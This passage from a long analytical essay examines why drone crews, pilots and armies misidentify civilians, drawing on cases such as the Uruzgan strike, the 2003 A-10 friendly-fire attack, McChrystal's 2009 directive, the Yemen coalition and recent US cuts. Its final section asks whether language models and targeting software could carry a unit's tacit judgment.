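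The pilot later told McHale that the crew would say "possible" when it was unsure of something a screener had reported. That habit is defensible in general, but the controller could not know that the doubt came from the crew and not from the specialists who had made the identification. Holder also notes that the crew had no authority to alter the screeners' reports.

The crew was only partly responsible for the next step. Around 06:20 the screeners reported an adolescent near a vehicle, and the sensor operator remarked that teenagers can fight. At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 men, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, the pilot radioed "potential adolescents" in their early teens, and the screeners agreed. By 07:40 the controller was saying that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was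 just as dangerous.

Nothing on the ground had changed in those two minutes. "Adolescent" is a fair word for a twelve-year-old, and a twelve-year-old can fire a rifle, so each reply was a reasonable answer to the one before. Together, the replies turned the best reason to doubt that this was a Taliban convoy into a question about how dangerous its youngest members were. The screeners' agreement added little, because they had agreed to a word without making a new observation.

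The helicopter crews may have heard even less. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), a blog post that quotes a published account at length, reports that they learned of three weapons and 21 men of fighting age, and that nobody told them about adolescents or children. A blog is a weak source for this, but the omission is consistent with how the rest of the information was passed on.

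### Who could have objected

Several people had the knowledge or the authority to slow things down. The screeners objected, but their messages reached the commander only through the drone crew. The headquarters in Kandahar was showing the drone's pictures on a large screen. According to Geographical Imaginations, the captain on duty there had little training and had held the post for three weeks, and his three senior officers were asleep. He told McHale that he had seen no need to wake anyone. Military lawyers were available at two bases, but none of the duty officers contacted them.

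The commander had Afghan soldiers beside him who might have been expected to know local habits. They told the Americans that nobody came down from there at night with lights on, and that they had seen reinforcements arrive like this before. The team's second-in-command recalled that the sense of an approaching attack "kept on building". But the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, travelling together in the dark for safety. Local advice can strengthen a mistake when the advisers don't know the customs of the people being watched.

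The arrangement made it easy to leave the judgment to someone else. The drone pilot said he was not so worried about possible civilian casualties "from our standpoint", because the decision was the commander's, but the commander depended on the pilot to tell him what was in the vehicles. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) blames both the drone crew, for ignoring or downplaying information that did not fit an attack, and the command posts, for failing to give the commander proper analysis. Four officers received formal reprimands and two junior officers milder admonishments.

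The investigation found no breach of the law or the rules of engagement, and Holder concludes from this that better compliance would not have saved the passengers. In Holder's view, the team was so occupied with making the strike lawful that it neglected the question of who the people were. The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about compliance, because the rules defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that the target itself was lawful, while the crew and the controller spoke of positively identifying weapons. McHale criticised this as a misunderstanding of the rules. If the team had asked whether these people were a lawful target, as the definition implied, it might have looked harder at the children.

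The episode fits the group thesis in one respect, because people in Nevada and Khod understood each other using a shared working meaning of "positive identification" that differed from the written one. A newcomer who learned the term from them would have learned their meaning. But in this case the written definition was better than the practice. Holder also points out that the investigators called the controller the "most mature voice on the radio" and did not seriously examine how he had recast the children as possible combatants. The investigators worked for the same military and may have found that exchange too ordinary to question.

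### "Well clear"

The drone crew dismissed signs that it was wrong, but a crew can also take such signs seriously, check them and become more certain of a mistake. On 28 March 2003, eight days into the invasion of Iraq, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British armoured patrol north-west of Basra. The attack killed Lance Corporal Matthew Hull and injured five other soldiers. In *War on video*, Mair, Elsey and colleagues compare the cockpit video with the pilots' testimony to a US Air Force investigation board.

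Two A-10 pilots were working with a controller on the ground. One had just attacked some missile launchers, and he told the controller about more Iraqi vehicles 800 metres north of the launchers. The other pilot noticed four other vehicles two or three kilometres to the west that seemed to have orange panels, which coalition vehicles carried so that pilots would recognise them. He told the first pilot this on a channel that only the two of them could hear.

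The lead pilot then asked the controller to confirm there were no friendly forces that far north. The controller knew nothing of the four vehicles and answered that the pilots were "well clear" of friendlies. The pilots took this answer to apply to the convoy. The panels still bothered them, so the lead pilot asked whether the party of a particular controller supporting British forces might be nearby, and was again told it was well clear. The other pilot asked what kind of rocket launchers were in the area, since he had begun to think the orange objects might be rockets. Radio interference blocked the question and he did not repeat it. About four minutes after they first saw the convoy, he attacked.

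The pilots' training at first helped them recognise the panels as a possible sign of friendly troops. They also checked more than once, as the board expected of competent pilots. But the controller who reassured them twice did not know which vehicles they meant, so neither reassurance was evidence about the convoy. Collins's idea of mismatched saliences describes the failure well, since the pilots did not realise what the controller needed to be told. They could have put it into words, and one sentence giving the convoy's position and mentioning the panels would probably have exposed the mistake.

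The board blamed undefined or non-standard terms such as "well clear". Asked what the phrase meant to him, the lead pilot said that if he had to pick a number, it would be four or five kilometres. The other pilot took it to mean that nobody was in the whole area they were attacking. They had flown and fought together without noticing that they understood the term differently. This seems to fit Turner's idea of similar habits better than Collins's idea of a single standard, although the lead pilot may never have thought of a distance until an investigator asked for one.

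Mair and colleagues doubt that more precise terms would have been enough. Listeners interpret even exact messages according to what they think is going on. In an earlier attack, the controllers had given the same pilots coordinates some way from the target they then described. After the attack on the British, several people radioed that there was friendly armour in the area and gave coordinates, but the pilots realised what they had done only when they saw blue smoke, a signal from friendly troops.

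### The same footage in different hands

The cockpit video leaked in 2007, during the British inquest into Hull's death. The US board had concluded that the pilots acted properly on what they reasonably understood, so nobody was to blame. The coroner, Andrew Walker, ruled the killing unlawful. The board and the coroner both had the video and accepted that the pilots had fired on their own side by mistake.

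According to Mair and colleagues, the board considered the shot as part of the whole mission and asked whether the pilots had acted as competent pilots should. The coroner considered the decision to fire on its own and judged it against outside standards such as the laws of armed conflict. An experienced pilot could have taught him what the radio calls meant, but he would still have had to decide whether men who had seen orange panels and received no answer to their last question were certain enough to shoot. Other pilots can report what they would have done, but the coroner did not need to have flown to judge whether that was good enough.

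Anyone watching the video hears both radio channels and knows how the incident ends, whereas the controller heard one channel and nobody involved knew the outcome. *Interpretive Asymmetry, Retrospective Inquiry and the Explication of Action* (2013), by the same researchers, examines how such difficulties made the footage problematic as evidence even for the military inquiry.

On 4 September 2009 a German officer ordered American F-15E crews to bomb two stolen fuel trucks stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, where a crowd had gathered. The American pilots had proposed flying low to scatter the people first, but the German command post had declined. Wilke (2017), in *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan*, notes that reported death tolls range from 50 to 179, and reported civilian deaths from none to 113. Wilke argues that what NATO officers saw in the images depended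 on their assumptions and vocabulary as well as on their cameras.

Relatives of the victims sued Germany for compensation, and a court in Bonn studied the infrared video, in which people appear as dots. Kolanoski (2017), in *Undoing the Legal Capacities of a Military Object*, reconstructs how the court concluded that the dots were Taliban. Kolanoski found that lawyers, judges and expert witnesses at the hearing avoided the words "combatant" and "civilian", and asked what a "military viewer" would make of the pictures. The court dismissed the claim in 2013.

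Asking what a military viewer would see is a sensible way to judge what the officer could have realised that night, but a poor way to find out who the dead were. A trained viewer can tell that a crowd round a fuel truck isn't running away. Telling whether its members came to fight or to fill a can with free petrol takes knowledge of the nearby villages. The court relied on the military view to decide who the dead were, when it could only help answer that question.

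### Rehearsing discrimination as a team

The sociologist Anthony King has studied soldiers in training, so his evidence does not depend on a disaster. The University of Warwick's *Command, Leadership and Urban Operations* describes his work linking research to training with the British Army, the Royal Marines and NATO. One of his subjects is close quarters battle, the techniques soldiers use to fight through buildings. Special operations forces developed these in the 1970s, and regular infantry have adopted them more recently.

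In a typical drill, four soldiers line up beside a door. The first to enter turns along one wall, the second turns the other way, and the last two follow the same pattern, so within a couple of seconds each has part of the room to watch. Some of the targets inside hold weapons, and others hold a telephone or nothing. The soldiers must shoot only the armed targets, call out what they find and avoid pointing their rifles at one another. They repeat the drill until nobody has to think about where to stand.

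The drill makes discrimination depend partly on the team. A soldier who trusts the others to cover the corners can spend an extra half second looking at a man's hands. If he doubts them, he has to watch the whole room and will probably shoot sooner. The shooting experiment that trained people to stop a response they had begun dealt with the individual's part of this skill. If trust in the team gives a soldier some of his time to look, he may do worse among people he has not drilled with. King's observations make this plausible, but his studies include no count of mistaken shots by practised and unfamiliar teams.

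The spread of the drills from special forces to ordinary infantry also shows that much of the skill can move between organisations. This took instructors and repetition, and a manual alone would hardly have been enough. A practitioner writing in Wavell Room, a British military journal, complained that the army lacked an effective way to turn its urban doctrine into tactical training and had not entirely settled which doctrine to follow. He saw the problem most clearly in close quarters battle. He proposed standardising the training, so he evidently thought that a written standard and better instruction could help considerably.

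Training of this kind teaches soldiers to see weapons quickly, but it gives them no practice in judging whether an armed man is a fighter or a householder, because whoever sets up the room has already decided that a target with a gun is an enemy.

### What the recordings leave out

Recordings usually become public only after something has gone wrong. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) remarked that little information about such killings normally comes out. Holder knows of no other public record of a drone crew's talk during a live operation, and accepts that one case cannot show how crews usually work.

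There are no public recordings of targeting teams making sound decisions, which limits what anyone can infer about the causes of mistaken attacks. The Uruzgan crew weakened an unwelcome report by adding "possible" to it, but crews may do the same on many nights when the doubt turns out to be justified or the commander calls off the strike. To know whether the habit leads to mistaken attacks, a researcher would have to compare how often it occurs before mistakes with how often it occurs before sound decisions.

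The Uruzgan transcript contains everything the drone crew said aloud, but it includes the controller only when he was on the radio to the crew. It omits his conversations with the ground force commander, who made the decision. The crew seems to have been surprised when the helicopters attacked. Researchers can therefore follow how the description of the convoy developed, but they have to rely on later interviews for the moment when the commander decided that the description was enough.

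Decisions to hold fire leave even less public evidence. If the controller had responded to the first report of children by telling everyone to wait until daylight, the vehicles would have driven on, no general would have interviewed 57 people, and no newspaper would have asked for the transcript. Holder wants governments to release recordings of uneventful operations as well. Armed forces already routinely collect cockpit audio and video, so researchers could compare these recordings with those already released without staging a new experiment.

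## Written restrictions issued, exported and withdrawn

Armies sometimes change the written limits on force for tens of thousands of people at once, and civilian deaths are counted before and after. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because one thing changes for reasons unrelated to research. In Afghanistan in 2009, a general gave trained units stricter written limits and pressed them to comply. In Yemen, the United States passed its lists and advice to a foreign coalition. Since 2025, the American government has dismissed or cut many of the people who enforced restraint, while the law of war has stayed the same. None of these is a clean experiment, because the fighting changed as well.

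### A stricter order in Afghanistan

In May 2009, American aircraft bombed the village of Garani in Afghanistan's Farah province during a long firefight. At least 26 civilians died. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), US Central Command concluded that the strikes were lawful but advised troops who faced no direct or imminent threat to prioritize avoiding civilian casualties.

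General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force, ISAF, in June and issued a tactical directive on 1 July. Such a directive explains a commander's intent and, unlike the rules of engagement, is not legally binding. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive Re-emphasizes Protecting Afghan Civilians* quotes his call for a "cultural shift" and his order to limit air support against residential compounds, the walled family homes of rural Afghanistan, which troops could bomb only under very limited conditions.

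The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, counted the civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces. The figures for 2008 come from UNAMA (2009), and those for 2009 from UNAMA's report on that year. The 2010 total and figure for air attacks are from UNAMA (2011), as given in UNAMA's announcements. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
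|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| From air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| From everything else | 276 | 237 | 269 |

The total fell by 388 in two years, and 381 of that drop was in deaths from air attacks, the kind of force that McChrystal restricted most precisely. Deaths on the ground, from night raids, checkpoint shootings and other causes, hardly changed.

For the *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict 2010* (2011), UNAMA and Afghanistan's human rights commission (AIHRC) sent investigators to the scene where they could, left out victims whose civilian status remained uncertain, and warned that they were probably missing some deaths. The totals combine Afghan and international forces, so they include deaths caused by troops McChrystal did not command. UNAMA set up its database only in 2009, which makes the 2008 figure a weaker baseline. If recording improved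 after that, the true fall may have been larger.

### What the directive changed

The fullest military account is the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, the US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010). A team led from Harvard University wrote it after two visits to Afghanistan in 2010, and the public version has many deletions. The team compared the first six months of 2009 with the same months of 2010, because fighting in Afghanistan slackened every winter. Civilian casualties from the air, both dead and wounded, fell by about half even though there were more troops and operations. They fell by 73 per cent for fixed-wing aircraft and 30 per cent for helicopters. The attack on the three vehicles in Uruzgan accounts for most of the difference between those two figures.

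Part of the reason was that crews bombed fewer compounds. Before the directive, air strikes that harmed civilians killed an average of ten civilians when they hit a compound or the ground next to one, and an average of one when they hit elsewhere. Afterwards, most strikes that harmed civilians involved individuals and vehicles. This change would have reduced civilian deaths even if crews had become no better at telling civilians from fighters.

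Soldiers on the ground still struggled to tell who was hostile. Casualties rose in "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers shout, signal, fire warning shots and finally shoot at someone who keeps coming. In the first half of 2010 these incidents became the largest cause of civilian casualties from ISAF's operations. Of 43 incidents the team examined, only four began with clear hostile intent, such as throwing rocks. In the rest, soldiers used the warnings to find out whether a person was hostile, and treated failure to obey as a sign of hostility. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps was supplying plastic shields and shin guards, which help against a crowd throwing stones but cannot show whether a distant driver has understood a signal.

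A written directive could help here too, but it had to be a different one. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of casualties that ISAF caused, reports that casualties from escalation of force fell by half after commanders issued directives about oncoming vehicles, though it describes its evidence on these changes as preliminary.

Many soldiers feared that the restrictions would get more of their own side killed. An article in War on the Rocks reports that civilian deaths caused by ISAF had fallen by 69 per cent by 2012, and that the available evidence shows no sustained rise in troop deaths during firefights, when soldiers would most have wanted air support. Casualty figures cannot determine how much risk soldiers must take to spare civilians. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro 2017) discusses "courageous restraint", the policy of accepting some extra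 danger for this purpose, and notes that it is unclear how much risk the law and morality require.

### Similar words with different results

Before McChrystal's 2009 directive, Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, had obtained a set of rules for approving operations in 2005, and ISAF had issued directives in 2007 and 2008. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper by the analyst Larry Lewis for the Joint Staff, argues that these did not stop the incidents that killed many people at once. Yet the 2009 directive mostly repeated the earlier ones, according to the 2010 study. One officer told the study team that, side by side, they were "practically the same".

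McChrystal did more than his predecessors to get the written restrictions followed. He raised civilian casualties in daily briefings and on visits, and he apologised in person after the worst incidents. "Directives only get you so far", he told the team, and he thought subordinates judged how serious he was by how many questions he asked. Air squadrons reviewed every strike each week, good and bad, and aircrew took a monthly test on invented cases. One unit met monthly to review its gun-camera footage and turned the directive into training scenarios. Pilots asked ground commanders whether anyone had seen a child, and some crews began to ask for the initials of whoever on the ground had identified the target, so that a particular person was answerable.

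This is close to a case in which the enforcement changed and the text did not, and the fall in deaths from air attacks suggests that enforcement caused most of that fall. But the comparison has weaknesses. The team depended on McChrystal and his successor, General David Petraeus, for its access. Lewis also found that directives worked better when they addressed the actual causes of the casualties, so the wording did matter. And special operations forces had caused about half of the civilian casualties attributed to American forces between 2007 and mid-2009. One of their two main elements then changed its methods, and commanders shifted the other towards training Afghans. Those changes would have saved lives even if the directive had not affected any other unit.

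The same directive also had effects ranging from none that the team could see to a complete change in how a unit operated. The team attributed this more to a unit's previous experience and its leaders' initiative than to formal training, which many soldiers called inadequate. Leaders who had fought insurgents before found the directive obvious. Marines in the south said they had come to rely on air strikes because they were quick and decisive, and that the directive sent them back to manoeuvre and rifles. Their account suggests that a text can revive a skill that a unit still has but no longer uses.

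Some of the missing knowledge arrived with people. Over four months in 2010, ISAF recorded 78 incidents in which it was clear whether its troops had been working alone or with Afghan forces. They were alone in 53 and with Afghans in 25, although Afghans took part in about 58 per cent of all operations. The relative risk of operating alone was therefore

(53 / 42) / (25 / 58) ≈ 2.9

Soldiers told the team that Afghan partners noticed who did not belong in a place and understood behaviour that foreigners could not explain. The ratio may exaggerate the Afghans' contribution, because ISAF may have taken them on its easier missions, and the database did not distinguish missions planned jointly from those where a few Afghan soldiers rode in the last vehicle. And the Afghan soldiers at Khod had reinforced the Americans' mistake.

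### Stricter than the general wrote

Caution grew as the directive passed from one headquarters to another, just as certainty had grown with the report in Uruzgan. An air commander gave his crews five further questions to ask before attacking, and some crews found these confusing or stricter than the directive. One Army brigade required an officer at battalion level or above to clear every bomb. Some soldiers came to believe that ISAF would tolerate no civilian casualties, and one commander no longer knew how much intelligence was good enough for an offensive operation.

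Soldiers also believed in restrictions that nobody had issued, and blamed the directive for unrelated problems. A unit that wanted to attack a compound occupied by insurgents asked the village elders, who telephoned the owners and confirmed that the family had fled. The soldiers attacked, believing they had good reason to break the directive, but it allowed the attack. After a firefight at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops blamed the directive for the lack of air support. An investigation found that communications had broken down at their higher headquarters, and McChrystal's text expressly allowed force in such circumstances.

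Petraeus replaced McChrystal's tactical directive in August 2010. DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010) quotes a new provision that barred subordinate commanders from restricting the guidance further without his approval. Stars and Stripes' *New, clarified rules issued for Afghan fight* reports that officials admitted most of the new directive repeated McChrystal's. According to the Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*, the change responded to a worry that some troops had avoided calling for aircraft even when it was appropriate.

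CENTCOM quotes Petraeus as writing that senior commanders "cannot anticipate every engagement" and that he expected his troops to follow his intent even more than the letter of the order. This resembles the regress of rules that opponents of full specification describe, but a general can address it in practice by correcting how people interpret his intent for as long as he is there to do so.

### Collateral damage estimation

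The procedure for predicting civilian harm is the part of targeting most fully written down. The American method has five levels, and at each one staff stop if the risk to civilians and protected places is low and continue if it is not.

1. They confirm what the target is and check for civilian or protected buildings within a set distance of it.
2. They consider the size of the target and whether a general class of weapon, such as a guided bomb, could destroy it without reaching those buildings.
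3. They choose a particular bomb and draw the area it would endanger.
4. They refine that area, allowing for the fuse, the direction of attack and the construction of the buildings nearby.
5. If civilians are still inside the area, they estimate how many would be killed or seriously hurt.

The inputs include the weapon's blast and fragments, its usual miss distance, and tables of how many people occupy each type of building by day and by night. In simplified form, the estimate at the fifth level adds up, for each building,

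casualties = A × d × f

where A is the floor area in danger, d is the number of people per square metre and f is the share of them that the weapon would kill or seriously hurt.

Return to the invented fuel depot at the edge of a town. Suppose that the bomb endangers 600 square metres of a block of flats and 500 square metres of a workshop, and that f is 0.5 for both. At night the tables give four people per 100 square metres in the flats and 0.2 in the workshop:

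600 × 0.04 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 12.5

The daytime estimate is 14.5, with 1.5 people per 100 square metres in the flats and four in the workshop, so the planner attacks at night. If the limit is 20, the local commander can approve the strike. But if refugees have doubled the number of people sleeping in the flats, the night estimate rises to 24.5. The decision should then go to a higher authority, but it will only if somebody knows about the refugees and changes the figure in the table.

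An outsider with the manual could do this arithmetic, and software can now do it quickly. The method excludes passers-by, explosions that the bomb sets off in the target, and weapons that malfunction. It also cannot correct errors in the intelligence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces announced fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and Human Rights Watch found that none had hit its intended target. Planners had often located the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about a hundred metres, so they might carefully estimate the blast around the wrong house.

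People also had to choose the limit. In that invasion it was 30, according to Marc Garlasco, who was then responsible for high-value targets at the Pentagon. A strike estimated to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. Later commanders in Afghanistan worked under much lower limits. The limits fell because governments and generals had changed their view of how much civilian deaths would harm them, and perhaps of how many they were entitled to cause, not because bombs had become more dangerous.

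The limit determines only who must approve an attack. Twelve expected deaths may still be excessive if the depot is nearly empty, and the method does not account for military advantage. But busy staff can easily come to treat anything under the limit as acceptable. Although the limit is explicit, the judgment it stands in for remains with the people who set it and those who approve attacks under it.

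The procedure is also easier to apply to planned strikes than to sudden ones. The US Department of Defense study found that most civilian casualties in Afghanistan came from unplanned uses of force, such as checkpoint shootings and air support in a firefight. These situations leave no time to work carefully through five levels.

### Lists and advice for the Saudi-led coalition

American forces had trouble passing such lessons even to one another and to NATO allies with common doctrine and many of the same officers. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that what troops had learned at checkpoints in Iraq did not seem to reach Afghanistan, and that what aircrews had learned in Afghanistan did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

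In March 2015, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen to restore the government that the Houthi movement had driven from the capital. The United States sold the coalition aircraft and bombs, refuelled its planes in the air until late 2018, and sent advisers. It also supplied lists of places not to bomb, which grew to thousands of sites, and trained Saudi personnel in the law of war and in estimating collateral damage. Lewis, by then an adviser at the State Department, travelled to Riyadh to help the coalition reduce civilian harm, and in 2016 the coalition set up its own team to investigate incidents. Unlike the laser builders who had only written descriptions, the Saudis had both the documents and visits from people who had used them.

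The Yemen Data Project, which compiles reports of air raids, recorded more than 8,600 of them by August 2016 and classed over a third as hitting non-military sites. Its figures depend on local and press accounts, and an outsider may not know that fighters were using a building. Particular cases leave less doubt about the result:

- In August 2016 aircraft destroyed a bridge on the main road from the port of Hodeidah to the capital, Sanaa, along which much of Yemen's food aid travelled. American officials said that it was on the list of places to spare.
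- The same month a bomb hit a hospital at Abs that Médecins Sans Frontières supported, killing 19 people. The charity had given the coalition its coordinates.
- In October 2016 aircraft bombed a funeral in Sanaa and killed about 140 people. The coalition's investigators said that Yemeni allies had passed on false information and that an air operations centre had ordered the strike without the coalition command's approval.
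- In August 2018 a bomb hit a bus in the market at Dahyan and killed dozens of children on a school trip. The coalition first called the strike legitimate. Its investigators later said that an order to spare the bus, because it was among civilians, had arrived too late.

A lack of shared practice explains some of this. A staff that has worked together for years knows whom to call when a convoy drives into a market, and it distrusts a tip from a single source. An adviser who visits a headquarters cannot teach these habits to an operations centre that bypasses it. The strikes on the funeral and the bus fit this explanation, if the coalition's account of them is true.

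A lack of tacit knowledge does not explain the attacks on the bridge and the hospital, because anyone who can read a coordinate can keep a bomb away from it, without sharing any experience with the person who wrote it down. Either nobody consulted the lists or somebody decided to attack despite them. The coalition also bombed for seven years, long enough to learn a good deal from its own mistakes if its commanders had made this a priority.

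Events after scrutiny ended also bear on the question of will. In October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council voted not to renew the group of experts that had been investigating all sides. Oxfam reported that civilian casualties in the war nearly doubled over the next four months, and that those from air raids rose far more steeply. But the fighting had also escalated, including Houthi attacks on the United Arab Emirates, a coalition member, so the loss of scrutiny may have had little to do with the increase.

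The United States did not make its help depend on results. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had not fully measured how far its advice and training had reduced civilian harm. McChrystal could question an American colonel every morning and end his career, but an American adviser in Riyadh had no such power over Saudi officers, and his government kept selling the bombs. The case is therefore weak evidence that practitioners cannot pass on their judgment to another force, because nobody with authority over the pilots consistently insisted that they use it.

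### Fewer lawyers, the same law

In February 2025 the US secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. These officers ran the services that train military lawyers and assign them to staffs. They did not approve individual strikes, so any effect on strikes would come slowly, through who gets promoted and how frankly junior lawyers advise generals.

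The same month, Hegseth reportedly eased President Biden's limits on strikes and raids outside recognised war zones, giving commanders more freedom to choose whom to attack. In September he told an assembly of generals that the United States would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". He argues that such restrictions get soldiers killed and take decisions away from the people who understand the fight. Petraeus had also worried about restrictions added at lower levels of command, but he kept the order to protect civilians and continued to insist on it.

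The Pentagon also began to dismantle the programme that had grown out of the Afghan lessons. Under a 2022 plan, it had created about 200 posts for people to track civilian harm, advise commands on preventing it and preserve lessons from one war for the next. Some worked in the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required by law. By spring 2026, according to press reports, most of the work had stopped and few of the specialists remained.

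Three sets of events since then bear on the effects, and each has another possible explanation.

From March to May 2025, American forces bombed the Houthis in Yemen. Airwars estimated that the bombing killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days, nearly as many as it had recorded from American action there in the previous 23 years. One strike hit a detention centre in Saada that held African migrants and, according to Houthi officials, killed 68 of them. But the campaign was far heavier than the earlier raids on suspected members of al-Qaeda, and its planning began within weeks of the dismissals.

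In September 2025 American forces began sinking boats that they said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific, and by early 2026 they had killed more than a hundred people. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but many specialists in the law of war deny this. In the first attack, a second strike killed two men who had survived the initial one and were clinging to the wreckage. The Pentagon's manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of one that is clearly illegal. Officials replied that the men might still have recovered the cargo and that the wreck was the target. The rule is explicit, but people dispute whether it applied and whether anyone present was in a position to say so.

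On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school at Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian officials said around 170 people died, most of them pupils. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. They had reportedly relied on old data that showed the school as part of the naval base next door, though a fence had separated the two for years.

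Critics of the cuts argue that the missing specialists were the people most likely to have checked the site against recent images. They may be right, but similar errors happened before the staffs were cut. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the databases still placed the embassy at its former address. The pace of the war also matters. If one strike in 500 went wrong because of old data, the nearly 900 strikes reported in the first twelve hours would produce about two such disasters even if everyone were as careful as before. It is hard to say how many civilians American forces killed, or to compare the rate with earlier wars, because Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran at the same time and the Iranian authorities restricted what outsiders could see.

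### What moved and what stayed behind

The Afghan directive is the strongest of the three cases against the claim that restraint cannot be separated from the people who practise it. Troops from dozens of countries reduced deaths from air strikes after receiving a few pages of text and constant pressure to follow it. They had not all learned restraint from one another. The rule they followed best, to keep bombs away from houses, was also the easiest to state, and an outsider could have checked whether they obeyed it.

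Soldiers' judgment of whether a driver who ignored a signal was a threat improved much later, if at all. That fits the earlier finding that deciding how much certainty is enough depends more on the group than estimating a blast does. But the later fall in checkpoint casualties suggests that improved written guidance can reduce how often soldiers have to make this judgment. For example, a patrol that lets a car pass before crossing the road does not need to know what the driver intended.

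Yemen and the changes since 2025 suggest that a text can remain unchanged but lose its effect. The coalition had the coordinates of the hospital, and American officers still have the rule about the shipwrecked. McChrystal noticed when the words made no difference and could do something about it. Someone in that role need not share the unit's tacit standards, since a minister, a judge or a foreign ally could ask many of the same questions. But they do need prompt, honest information about who died and the authority to act on it. In Afghanistan the military had no reliable civilian casualty figures until the eighth year of the war, and the Pentagon's cuts included the office that might have kept such figures ready for the next war.

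## Language models and targeting software as tests of the claim

McChrystal kept asking about civilian casualties because soldiers could misread or ignore his directive. With software, he would not need to keep asking. A program set to highlight every vehicle that scores above 80 will do so at any hour and under any commander. If engineers could put a unit's standard into a program, they would solve the problem of enforcement and refute the claim that the judgment cannot be separated from the people who practise it.

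Language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of human writing to produce text, show how much of a society's knowledge a machine can learn from what people write down. Targeting systems such as the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender already help armies choose whom and what to attack.

### Learning from a society without growing up in it

Harry Collins used to criticise computers for following rules that programmers had written themselves or collected by interviewing experts. Such programs described a society from outside and failed wherever people bend a rule without thinking about it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that neural networks are different. They adjust to examples, so they can keep up with a language as it changes, and he considers this much closer to the way people acquire a culture.

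Collins still thinks language models lack something, and he explains it by the order in which people learn. He pictures a society as groups within groups, like the florets of a cauliflower. A small child learns at home to speak and to tell truth from lies, which he calls primary socialisation. School adds more specialised knowledge, and a profession adds the most specialised of all. A language model doesn't go through primary socialisation. It learns from text first, and then its developers correct what it says, so whatever moral training it gets comes last.

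As an example, Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, and it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. Newer models make up less, but his argument does not depend on this example because it is about how the models learn.

A recruit arrives with eighteen years of upbringing that the army did not provide and takes for granted, so no manual has to explain to him why a crying child matters. A moral upbringing does not guarantee restraint, since the Australian patrol commanders whom Brereton investigated had parents and teachers too. But it can give a soldier a reason to object that does not come from his unit, and some of the men who talked to investigators may have relied on one. A program trained only on the unit's own target files would lack that outside basis for refusing a target. A general language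 model might do better, because its training text contains a great deal of moral argument. Collins would say that the model only imitates what it has read, but a refusal that imitates conscience would protect a family near the target as well as a sincere one would, provided the model refused reliably.

### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

Experts also tell one another things that they never write down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, think that language models lack this kind of knowledge. Simon Thorne is a computer scientist, and their main example comes from Collins's years among physicists who detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. Collins sent a few of these physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that detectors of the standard design could not do the job. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures.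 They decided not to pursue it all the same, and Collins drew up a list of their grounds:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the paper's style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or anything similar by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
7. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors, who cited one another.
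8. It was a typical attack on the theory of relativity, and physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously.

Collins supplied the first ground, and the physicists supplied the others. Collins and Thorne regard almost all of these grounds as tacit, and say physicists learn to judge in this way mainly by talking within small groups of specialists. Language models have access to the published papers but not to these conversations.

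The list is slightly awkward for this argument because the physicists could state their reasons when Collins asked, so much of the knowledge behind it looks like what he calls relational. Someone could even turn the seventh ground into a formula by counting how often a paper cites its author's friends. Collins and Thorne answer that nobody would know where to set the limit, and that their own paper, which cites Collins many times, might fail the test. This is a good answer because people can agree on what to count and still not know how much is too much. A crew has the same problem when deciding how certain it must be before it fires.

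Grounds that begin with "never heard of" are harder to copy than they look, because their value depends on who gives them. Most people have never heard of the journal, whatever its quality, but if someone who has read the field for twenty years hasn't heard of it, that is evidence against it. Similarly, "nobody stops a car there at night" is useful evidence only if the speaker has watched the road for months. A written record of the remark would lose most of its value unless the reader knew who had made it.

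A model that judged papers by how often physicists discuss the ideas in them would reject cranks, but it would also reject every new theory. The physicists knew of this risk, and one mentioned that they might miss an unknown Einstein. A program that treated anything rare as suspicious would make the same mistake by wrongly flagging a village with unusual watering hours.

### A goat after the apocalypse

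Collins and Thorne also used the Monty Hall puzzle to test whether language models reason about a new situation or repeat what people have written about similar ones. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes and shows a goat. The contestant can then switch to the remaining box. A contestant who wants the car should switch, because the first choice had a one in three chance of being the car and the remaining box now has a two in three chance.

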